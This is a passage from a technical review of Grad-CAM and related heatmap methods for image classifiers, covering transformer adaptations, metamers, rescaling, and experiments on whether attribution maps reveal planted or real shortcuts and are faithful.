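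As Eshghi and colleagues put it, locality is built into convolution, while attention carries long-range relations. Applying Grad-CAM to a transformer means treating its tokens as if they were cells. In the usual adaptation, software puts the 196 patch tokens back in their original 14 by 14 arrangement and treats each position in the token's list of numbers as a channel. If $t_{ik}$ is the $k$th number in token $i$, the weight for that channel and the resulting map are

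$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{196}\sum_i \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial t_{ik}}, \qquad L^c_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k\,t_{ik}\right).$$

The software leaves out the class token and enlarges the map as usual. Wall and colleagues found that the tokens may have to come from a layer earlier than the last.

An example with two patches shows what can go wrong. Suppose one patch shows a wheel and the other shows empty sky, and each token is a single number, 4 for the wheel and 0 for the sky. In the attention step, the sky token gives a weight of 0.75 to the wheel and 0.25 to itself. With $V=1$, its new value is

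$$0+0.75\times4+0.25\times0=3.$$

If the head reads only the sky token, the score is 3. HiResCAM would assign all 3 points to the sky and none to the wheel. This is correct for the tokens, but the information came entirely from the wheel. Replacing the wheel with more sky would lower the score to 0, yet a user would conclude from the heatmap that the wheel didn't matter.

This example is deliberately extreme, and it doesn't show how often trained transformers store information this way. In practice, tokens may represent their own patches well enough for a map to be useful. But neither the network's design nor a map that highlights the object proves that they do.

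Many methods designed for transformers use attention weights instead, especially those between the class token and the patches. These weights show which tokens the class token drew on, but by then a patch token may already contain information from other patches. Eshghi and colleagues caution that attention alone is not an explanation, and they list aligning tokens with pixels as one of the remaining difficulties for token- and patch-based methods.

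The test that Sacha and colleagues used on prototypes would also work here. After making a token map, a user could keep the highlighted patches the same, change the rest of the photograph and run the network again. If the highlighted tokens changed a great deal, they would contain information from outside those patches.

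## What a last-layer heatmap cannot show about the layers before it

Grad-CAM works from a single run of the network, and all it uses from the front end is the activations from that run. The map therefore doesn't show how the front end would respond to a changed photograph. Running the network again on the changed photograph provides that information.

### The invariance argument

In the earlier notation, the front end $g$ turns a photograph $x$ into activations $A=g(x)$, and the head $h$ turns those activations into class scores. Grad-CAM's map for class $c$, written $L^c(x)$, depends only on $A$ and on the gradients at $A$ of $h^c$, the head's score for that class. Resizing and rescaling for display add nothing about the front end either. So if two front ends $g_1$ and $g_2$ feed the same head and produce the same activations for one photograph $x_0$, they get the same map:

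$$g_1(x_0)=g_2(x_0)\;\Rightarrow\; L^c_1(x_0)=L^c_2(x_0).$$

This holds even if $g_1$ and $g_2$ give completely different activations for every other photograph.

The gradient of the score with respect to a single pixel $x_p$ shows what is missing:

$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{k,i,j}\frac{\partial h^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial A^k_{ij}}{\partial x_p}.$$

The first factor describes how the score changes with the activations, and the second describes how the activations change with the pixel. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass after the first factor. CAM, HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM also leave out the second factor, so a better way of weighting the cells doesn't solve the problem. Score-CAM is a partial exception, because it runs the whole network on masked photographs to find its channel weights.

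### Two front ends with the same map

In this example, the image is a row of four pixels with values 3, 2, 4 and 1, and the last layer has one feature map with two cells. One front end sets the left cell to the sum of the left two pixels, and another sets it to the sum of the right two. Both leave the right cell at 0. The head uses global average pooling and a class weight of 2.

Both sums are 5, so both front ends produce the activations $(5, 0)$. The average activation is 2.5 and the score is $2\times2.5=5$. The gradient is $2/2=1$ in each cell, so the Grad-CAM map is $(5,0)$ in both cases.

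| | Front end that adds the left pixels | Front end that adds the right pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Class score | 5 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM map | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Score with the right half blanked | 5 | 0 |
| Score with the left half blanked | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient times input, per pixel | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 1) |

Both maps would colour the left half of the image red, which is right for the first network but wrong for the second. Blanking half of the image is enough to tell the networks apart. Gradient times input also separates them, because it computes the gradient back to the pixels. Score-CAM runs the whole network but doesn't separate them, because with only one channel, any positive weight gives the same rescaled map.

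The second front end has the fault described in the previous section, since its left cell depends on the right half of the image. The argument also holds without misplaced cells. Suppose a third front end sets the left cell to 2.5 times the second pixel. The map is again $(5,0)$, but the left cell now depends only on the left half. If the first pixel changes from 3 to 0, the score falls to 2 with the first front end and stays at 5 with the third. In a real network, the equivalent might be one cell that responds to an object's shape and another that responds to its texture.

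Making a new heatmap after the change wouldn't help in this case. The first network's map would be $(2,0)$ and the third's $(5,0)$. Rescaling turns both into $(1,0)$, so the user has to compare the scores instead.

### Whether pixel-level attributions avoid the problem

Tracing the attribution back to the pixels solves the four-pixel example, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution will predict how a network responds to changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides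 a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory, have both properties.

A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the feature's present value be 1, and compare

$$f_1(v)=v,\qquad f_2(v)=3v-2v^2.$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the feature's current value, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the feature to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88.

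Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in any reasonably rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Many pairs of models have the same attribution for an example but behave in arbitrarily different ways near it. In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether the output will rise or fall, or whether it depends on the feature at all.

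The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, and the argument about Grad-CAM doesn't depend on it. The theorem shows what is possible within a class of models, so it doesn't give the failure rate for trained networks, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To test whether a model relies on a watermark on an X-ray, one would change the watermark and see whether the prediction changes.

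### What trained front ends ignore

One could object that training would rarely produce front ends like those in the example. Two networks trained on the same photographs to recognise the same objects might respond to changes in much the same way, so the missing information would seldom matter.

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at some layer of a network but may look nothing like it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations matched. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of two random training images match each other, and if the network gave it the same class as the photograph.

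They did this for five networks trained on ImageNet and five more trained on larger datasets, then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early layers, but many from the final layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on that group. The networks still classified them as accurately as the original photographs, because activations that match at one layer also match at every later layer, including the class scores.

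Feather and colleagues didn't make heatmaps, but the invariance argument applies to their metamers. If a metamer matches a photograph of a dog at the last convolutional layer, and the head uses global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM must produce nearly identical "dog" maps for the two images, even though the metamer looks like noise.

This proves that ordinary training produces front ends that discard a great deal of information. The four-pixel example also assumes that two trained front ends will produce the same activations for one photograph, which this result doesn't establish. That is extremely unlikely, since separately trained networks don't even arrange their channels in the same order. Metamers are also found by deliberate search, so a user is unlikely to come across one by accident.

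The better evidence against the objection is that different networks ignore different things. Feather and colleagues found that people's recognition of a network's metamers closely followed how well other networks recognised them, which suggests that each network ignores some changes that others do not. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also found that other networks had trouble recognising a standard network's metamers from layer 4, which in a ResNet is the last group of convolutional blocks. A change to the input can therefore leave one network's last layer almost the same while greatly altering another's.

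How strange these blind spots look depends partly on the method used to find them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches without gradients for changes that a network ignores, and other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than the metamers. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched several networks at once and produced natural-looking images even at late layers. So networks do seem to share sensible invariances, as the objection supposes, along with others specific to each network.

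Feather and colleagues found that metamers became easier to recognise, though still not as easy as photographs, when training included images altered to fool the network. Metamers from networks trained without labels were about as hard to recognise as those from ordinary networks. A Grad-CAM map doesn't show which kind of early layers the network has. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also cite work in which researchers deliberately altered a network to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

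### The cat and dog classified as an airliner

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog to fool VGG, which changed the earlier layers' response a lot without changing the maps much. VGG was almost certain that the altered photograph showed an airliner, yet the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals.

The probabilities give some idea of what happened to the scores. The softmax at the end of the network makes the ratio of two probabilities depend on the difference between the raw scores:

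$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=e^{\,y^a-y^b}.$$

After the alteration, "boxer" had a probability of $1.1\times10^{-20}$ and "tiger cat" $6.5\times10^{-17}$. The airliner score must therefore have been about 46 points above the boxer score and 37 above the tiger cat score. This puts tiger cat almost 9 points ahead of boxer, although boxer had been more probable in the original photograph. Raising only the airliner score would have left the two animals in the same order, so at least one of their scores must have changed substantially.

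Neither map showed this. Because rescaling hides the size of the class score, the boxer map would look much the same whether the boxer score fell sharply or held steady while the airliner score rose sharply. We can't tell from the probabilities which of these happened, because they depend only on differences between scores.

The maps also can't show where in the network the change arose, because Grad-CAM was applied only at the last convolutional layer. The head was the same for both photographs, so its scores could differ only because the activations it received differed. Somewhere in the thirteen convolutional layers, a difference too small to see in the photographs grew large enough to change the scores. Comparing the two photographs' activations layer by layer would show where it grew.

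Selvaraju and colleagues interpret the unchanged maps as robustness, which makes sense if the goal is to find the dog. But two normal-looking maps of a cat and a dog don't help explain why the classifier is wrong, and they could be falsely reassuring. A map for "airliner" might at least show which cells supported the new answer. The demonstration uses one photograph, so it is weak evidence about how Grad-CAM responds to adversarial changes in general.

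### Putting maps on a common scale

Part of this problem comes from the display and is easy to fix. Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, give an example from a network that told cats from dogs with 99 per cent accuracy. The "dog" map for a photograph of a cat was stronger than the one for a correctly classified dog, because each map was scaled separately. Rescaling can also distort a single map. An extreme value can make everything else look about equally important, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes.

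Li and colleagues instead set the scale from the range of values across a whole dataset and kept the negative values. They then measured how closely each map's total followed the class score. For Grad-CAM, the correlation rose from 0.892 to 0.999 on ImageNet and from 0.754 to 0.995 on the cats and dogs.

Correlations this high are not very surprising in a network with global average pooling and one linear layer. The cells of the unscaled map add up to the class score minus its bias, so a method that preserves their size should follow the score almost perfectly. A common scale doesn't help when the problem comes from averaging the gradients. On a set of handwritten digits classified by a small attention-based network, Grad-CAM's correlation was −0.678 without the common scale and −0.811 with it, so stronger maps went with lower scores. HiResCAM's formula gave 0.999 with the common scale.

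A common scale would have shown any collapse in the boxer score, but not a rise in the airliner score while the boxer score stayed the same. It also adds no information about the earlier layers.

### Different maps from similar predictions

Networks that behave alike can also produce different heatmaps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether networks that predict human judgements about equally well produce similar heatmaps. For the judgements, 25 people rated how authentic AI-generated images looked. Removing categories that were never meant to look real, such as illustrations, left 1,367 images.

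They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small new head on each to predict the average rating. They repeated this ten times per network with different random starting weights and different divisions of the images, and made Grad-CAM maps after removing channels that didn't help the prediction. One of the six, Barlow Twins, is a ResNet-50 trained without labels.

The table gives each network's correlation with the human ratings before and after controlling for image quality, which people had rated separately. The last two columns compare the maps from the ten versions of the same network. Overlap is the area shared by the brightest 5 per cent of two maps, divided by the total area those bright regions cover.

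| Network | Correlation with ratings | Correlation without quality | Correlation between maps | Overlap of brightest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

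Agreement between versions of the same network was mostly high, but all ten versions had the same frozen front end. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that the agreement therefore measures only the stability of the new head. It measures even less for the two VGGs, because their new head came after fully connected layers that were also frozen.

Maps from different networks agreed much less. Their average correlation was low to moderate, though it varied widely from image to image. The VGG maps differed most from the rest, which fits the table: once quality was removed, the VGGs predicted almost nothing about authenticity. They had learned to predict authenticity ratings by tracking quality, which could not be seen from their overall accuracy.

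Some of the disagreement may come from Grad-CAM rather than from real differences between the networks. To check, Re Depaolini and Hasson also made occlusion maps, which test the whole network. These maps agreed even less. The correlation between networks was close to zero on average, except between the two VGGs, where it was 0.35. Grad-CAM's failings therefore can't explain all of the disagreement, although occlusion maps are noisier than Grad-CAM maps, and noise lowers correlations.

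Networks with similar accuracy can still behave differently, so the study doesn't show that networks with identical behaviour have different maps. Two networks that each correlate at about 0.63 with the ratings could be right about different images, and their predictions could be unrelated to each other. The ten versions of DenseNet come closer to behaving identically. They shared a front end and their predictions correlated at 0.90, but the brightest parts of their maps overlapped by only 0.41.

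Re Depaolini and Hasson also found no significant relation, within each network, between how consistent an image's maps were and how well the network predicted its rating. This matters when developers train a new head on a frozen, pretrained network, a common way to build classifiers. If they retrain the head several times, every heatmap still depends on the same frozen layers, with the same blind spots, so getting the same heatmap each time is not independent confirmation.

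## Which shortcuts a last-layer heatmap reveals and which it hides

People often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the label means. A heatmap assigns one number to each position in the image, so what it can show about a shortcut depends on where the shortcut is.

Some shortcuts are in the object's surroundings, like the rails under a train. Others are on the object itself, as when a network recognises a cat by the texture of its fur instead of its shape. A third kind, such as a slight blur, a colour cast or the effect of a scanner's settings, can affect the whole image.

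A last-layer heatmap should have a good chance of revealing a shortcut that lies outside the object, if the two are far enough apart for the map's coarse grid to separate them. It shouldn't be able to reveal a shortcut on the object itself, because the map highlights the object whichever cue the network uses. If a shortcut affects the whole image, there is no correct place for the map to highlight.

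### Doctors and nurses

Grad-CAM's best-known success is with the first kind of shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82 per cent.

The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. This was consistent with the network's errors, which included labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It then scored 90 per cent on a more balanced test set.

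A face is part of the person in the photograph, but the map could separate it from the clothing and equipment that would be reasonable evidence of the person's job, because they are in different places.

The bias was hard to detect from accuracy alone. A classifier that used only gender would be right on 85.5 per cent of images with the search engine's proportions, the average of 78 and 93. It would be right half the time on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class.

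The map showed only that the face region mattered. The cue could have been age, skin tone or expression rather than gender. The researchers identified gender as the cue by looking at the errors and counting the men and women in the search results. Someone who already suspected gender could have done both without a heatmap, so the map helped by suggesting what to check.

The rise from 82 to 90 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper doesn't make clear whether both figures come from the same test. The added images may also have helped by making the training set more varied. Still, the maps, the errors and the skewed search results all suggest the same shortcut.

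### Shape, texture and other cues on the object

Networks also use cues on the object. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues on ImageNet networks that are biased towards texture, and other research on networks that rely on skin tone. When Grad-CAM adds up the channels in its last step, it loses some of the information about which cue the network used. Suppose two channels are active in the same cell, one responding to stripes and the other to the curve of a cat's back. If the stripes contribute 5 and the curve 1 in one network, and these contributions are reversed in another, both maps show 6 in that cell.

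Showing each channel's contribution separately could recover these numbers, and concept relevance propagation is partly based on this idea. But readers would still need to know what each channel responds to, which depends on the earlier layers. A late channel that responds to cats could rely mainly on fur textures or mainly on outlines.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They note that Grad-CAM easily locates the cat, but that its coarse map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". Their solution, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the stripes, ears and eyes.

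The visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them. They come from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes between classes and probably highlights strong edges whether or not they support the class. Combining it with a Grad-CAM map that covers the cat would show the stripes even if the network had relied on the cat's outline.

A more direct test is to change one cue and keep the other. For the train photograph, one could replace the locomotive's texture but keep its outline, then measure how far the train score falls.

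### Shortcuts that affect the whole image

Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can leave traces across a whole image, and a simple calculation shows how a heatmap could hide them.

Take a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, where the class score is the average of the cells in the CAM map. Suppose one channel responds to a colour cast and is equally active everywhere. It adds the same amount $c$ to every cell:

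$$M_{ij}=m_{ij}+c,$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the contribution of everything else. After the usual rescaling for display, each cell becomes

$$\frac{M_{ij}-\min M}{\max M-\min M}=\frac{m_{ij}-\min m}{\max m-\min m}.$$

The constant $c$ cancels, so the colour cast has no effect on the picture.

For example, suppose the object contributes 3, 1, 0 and 0 to the four cells of a small map. The score is their average, 1, and the map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 is 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. If the colour cast adds 10 to every cell, the values become 13, 11, 10 and 10 and the score rises to 11, but the rescaled map does not change. The heatmap highlights only the object, even though the colour cast contributed 10 of the 11 points.

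Grad-CAM gives the same picture here because none of the values are negative. Software that divides by the maximum without subtracting the minimum would show 1, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.77. The image would be almost uniformly red, which might lead a user to question it.

Real shortcuts are less uniform than this. Blur, for instance, changes an image most where there would otherwise be sharp edges, so a channel that detects blur may be more active there. If the object has the most edges, the map could highlight it for that reason.

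### Planted shortcuts: tests that included Grad-CAM

Researchers test explanation methods by adding a shortcut to the training images, training a network on them and seeing whether the methods reveal the shortcut. They also have to check that the network uses the shortcut, since it may do well enough without it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by randomly reassigning the labels on photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the label. (This is a different Zhou from the one who introduced CAM.) They then altered the photographs that had one of the two labels by adding a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a change in brightness or a shift in hue. Each alteration affected only a known region. A network could do much better than chance only by using the alteration.

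They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70 classified more than 95 per cent of test photographs correctly. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall in the region where the alteration could appear. The researchers tested five methods: pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on versions of the image with parts hidden.

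None of the five methods consistently put nearly all the attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would put 40 per cent there. Grad-CAM did worse, though some of its shortfall may come from its coarse grid, which spreads colour past the edge of a region even when it highlights the right cells.

All the alterations in this study, including those to blur and hue, had definite positions in the image. A blur that covered the whole photograph would be a harder test in practice, but this measure couldn't detect a failure, because every map puts 100 per cent of its attribution in the correct region when that region is the whole image.

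The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence. A network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other label, and the map should then highlight the empty place where the watermark would have been. This is particularly difficult for Grad-CAM. If a channel responds only to the watermark, its activation is zero when there is no watermark, so it adds nothing to the map whatever its weight. Zhou and colleagues think the networks probably detected the watermark when it was present and defaulted to the other label when it wasn't.

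They also tested the more realistic case in which the bird and the shortcut both predict the label. They kept each original label with probability $r$, which they varied from 0.5 to 1, and used the Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, to work out how much credit the altered region should get. Using no information gives an accuracy of 0.5. For a network that is always right, the altered region alone gives an accuracy of 1, and the rest of the photograph alone gives at most $r$. The Shapley value averages the gain from adding the region to nothing and the gain from adding it to the rest:

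$$v\ge\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big]=\tfrac12(1.5-r).$$

The total gain is 0.5, so the region should get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, or 70 per cent if $r$ is 0.8. SHAP followed the expected pattern for watermarks, and so did pixel gradients when the watermark was present. The other alterations and methods did not show the pattern clearly. The formula is only one reasonable way to divide credit, so a departure from it is less serious than a failure in the first experiment, where only the altered region was useful.

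Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, also tested Grad-CAM. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the images of patients with the condition. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted strip covering the bottom of the image.

Their main measure was the share of altered pixels that fell in the top 10 per cent of the heatmap. They used only images where adding the artefact changed the network's prediction. A second measure compared the heatmaps with and without the artefact. Since the prediction had changed, the heatmap should change too, especially for networks trained on many images with the artefact.

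The paper tested Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, LIME, SHAP and a method that generates altered images on a ResNet-50. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heatmaps. SHAP and Attri-Net scored best, and the gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, scored poorly. The paper shows the scores only as curves, so it is hard to judge exactly how much worse Grad-CAM was.

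The artefacts all had definite positions, so a map of where the evidence lies should have been able to show them. Grad-CAM's poor results can't be explained by its use of one weight per channel, which is enough for the head of a standard ResNet-50. The coarse grid is a more likely reason, especially for thin lines. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way that people could readily interpret. SHAP's results also depended on the artefact's size and shape, as it did extremely well on the compact tag but struggled with the lines.

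These studies suggest that Grad-CAM doesn't reliably reveal a shortcut just because the shortcut occupies its own part of the image. In the doctor and nurse photographs, the shortcut was a face, which is often large and easy to recognise. Thin lines or a small change in hue are harder to find, and users are less likely to think of them beforehand.

### Tests without Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues tested pixel gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM. All four methods trace attributions back to the pixels, so the results still show whether carrying the calculation through the early layers makes shortcuts easy to find.

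They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, they added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur) to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes made the network predict that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

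They then used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the three tasks. In the middle column, the images contain the tag but the network doesn't rely on it.

| Method | Network relies on tag | Network doesn't rely on tag | Network relies on blur |
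|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 0.51–0.71 | 0.42–0.76 | 0.13–0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.13–0.35 |

The methods found the tag reasonably well, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, pixel gradients scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the network relied on it.

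The low scores for blur fit the prediction that diffuse shortcuts are harder to show, although this blur was limited to the background. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Pixel-level maps are speckled, so they may match a large, even region poorly whatever they highlight. The paper's appendix also lists blur scores of 0.49 to 0.92 on the hand X-rays, under a differently named measure, without explaining the difference from the lower scores.

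Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. People answered from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 from people who saw only the predictions and 3 from those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. It was 3 even when the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

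Only the group that had received the warning and used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can reveal the shortcut only if the user thinks to test for it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much explanations differ between networks that rely on a shortcut and networks that don't. By this measure, explanations often contain a good deal of information about the shortcut, but in a form that people can't easily see. This is compatible with the user study, since a statistical test may distinguish two sets of maps that look alike to a person.

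### Visible features that the network doesn't need

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined these false alarms more closely. They also left out Grad-CAM and instead tested integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution, a method related to guided backpropagation. Their starting point was Lapuschkin and colleagues' well-known use of relevance propagation to find a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. Clark and colleagues asked whether the method had highlighted the watermark because the classifier relied on it or because it was easy to see.

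They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help predict the class. The third had no watermarks. They then tested the first group of networks on photographs where the watermark no longer predicted the class, which confirmed that these networks relied on it. The chance that such a network would rate a random dog photograph as more likely to show a dog than a random cat photograph fell from 92 to 79 per cent.

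In all three groups, the watermark's location got about twice as much attribution as the average area when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. Whether the watermark was present explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in attribution, while whether it had been a useful shortcut or equally common in both classes during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

Some of this attribution may be correct, because a feature can affect a network's score without helping it predict the label. Networks trained without watermarks became slightly less accurate when half the test photographs had one, so the watermark must have changed some of their scores. The comparison between the first two groups is more convincing, because both had trained on watermarks and only the first had learned to use them as a shortcut. Even the second group might have responded to the watermark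 to recognise an animal partly covered by it.

Clark and colleagues also tested a shortcut that affected the whole image by darkening half of the animal photographs in a training set and brightening half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images ranked pairs correctly 97 per cent of the time on similar photographs, but only 64 per cent when brightness no longer depended on the class.

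The photographs had separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, so the methods could give lightness its own attribution. For most methods, this attribution depended mainly on how bright the test photograph was and hardly on whether the network had learned to use brightness. Deconvolution was an exception, because it gave lightness more attribution on both darkened and brightened photographs only for networks trained with the shortcut. A Grad-CAM map can't give lightness its own attribution, because it has only one number for each position.

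Grad-CAM may be less likely than these methods to highlight a watermark that the network doesn't use. On a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, a channel with no weight for a class adds nothing to that class's map, however strongly a watermark activates it. But if a watermark activates a channel that the class does use, the map will highlight it. Sun and colleagues noted that guided backpropagation highlighted artefacts about equally whether or not the network relied on them, but they didn't single out Grad-CAM for the same fault. This is only slight evidence in Grad-CAM's favour. Repeating the cat and dog experiment with Grad-CAM included would give a clearer answer.

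### Whether it is enough to say where

One defence of Grad-CAM is that the map is only meant to show where the evidence is, so it is unfair to criticise it for not separating texture from shape. Selvaraju and colleagues sometimes describe the map as a picture of where the network has to look to make a decision.

A last-layer heatmap is useful for locating shortcuts on the object. If the network used the cat's fur, a map that covers the cat is correct, and the mistake is to assume that the network used the cat's shape. The heatmap is less useful for whole-image shortcuts, because it doesn't indicate that location is uninformative. In the colour-cast example, it still highlights the object, which contributed only 1 of the 11 points.

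The defence doesn't apply to the tests by Zhou and colleagues or Sun and colleagues, because their artefacts had definite positions. A method that misses those artefacts has failed to show where the evidence is.

The Grad-CAM paper presents its visualisations as a way to detect bias and decide how far to trust a network. A map that shows only position can be enough to detect bias, because a red patch in a suspicious place gives the user something to investigate. Deciding that a network is free of shortcuts is harder. Even if the map highlights the object, the network may be using a shortcut on the object or one that affects the whole image, and the map may not show a small one elsewhere.

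Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real network. The user plants a known feature in the training data, trains a network that has to rely on it, and checks that the method highlights it. A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays could test whether Grad-CAM can detect a tag of the same size on the same kind of image. The test wouldn't help with shortcuts nobody thought to plant.

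## Whether a heatmap that finds the object is a faithful one

People who see a red patch over the locomotive tend to conclude that the network used the locomotive and that the heatmap is faithful. This reasoning is circular, because the patch shows that the network used the locomotive only if the heatmap is faithful, and inferring faithfulness from the patch's location assumes that the network used the locomotive.

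### Overlap with the object

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should judge whether an explanation is correct by how much the heatmap overlaps the object's outline. Developers make heatmaps because a network might rely on something other than the object, and whenever it does, a faithful map will overlap the outline poorly. The same objection applies to asking people which map is better focused on the object, because they are estimating the overlap by eye.

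Suppose a separate program outlines trains without using the classifier. If its outlines were treated as heatmaps, their overlap score would be nearly perfect for every classifier, including one that used only the rails.

In Draelos and Carin's own tests on the ResNet version, Grad-CAM, the less faithful method, had a higher overlap with the object than HiResCAM (31.8 per cent against 29.1). They chose the best threshold separately for each method, class and network, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the difference. Grad-CAM only tended to do better, though. On ResNet it had the higher overlap in 13 of the 20 classes, HiResCAM in five, and they tied in two. On the DenseNet version, Grad-CAM led in 11 classes and HiResCAM in nine.

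People's judgements of focus didn't always match how well the maps overlapped the objects' outlines either. Workers had mostly rated Grad-CAM's train maps as more focused, but HiResCAM's overlapped slightly better with the trains, at 43.0 per cent against 41.5. The same was true for birds and dogs. This may be partly because the workers saw only a sample of the photographs, but a smooth, round highlight may also just look more focused.

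Localisation still has some value as evidence. Grad-CAM isn't given object outlines, so if its "dog" map lands on the dog and its "cat" map on the cat, the information about their positions must have come from the network. This shows that channels with a high weight for a class tend to be active over objects of that class, but not which of those active cells the head used.

Draelos and Carin conclude that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of network. That seems too strong. A proof about the head doesn't cover the front end, and experiments can also establish what a network relies on. For example, researchers can randomise the labels so that only a planted watermark predicts them.

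They also suggest that once a method is known to be faithful, its overlap with the object can be used to evaluate the network instead of the method. They infer from HiResCAM's low scores that their networks made some use of backgrounds and accompanying objects. But overlap can also be low because the network uses only part of the object. If a person's face takes up a tenth of the area inside their outline, a map confined to the face has an overlap of 10 per cent without touching the background.

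### Grids of four photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, tested heatmaps on grids of photographs instead of using outlines. They joined four photographs from different classes into a square of 448 by 448 pixels and gave it to a network trained on single photographs. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence when given each one alone. The heatmap for the top-left photograph's class should fall in the top-left quarter.

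This test is the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, and comes from earlier work by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for photograph $i$ in a grid of four is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}.$$

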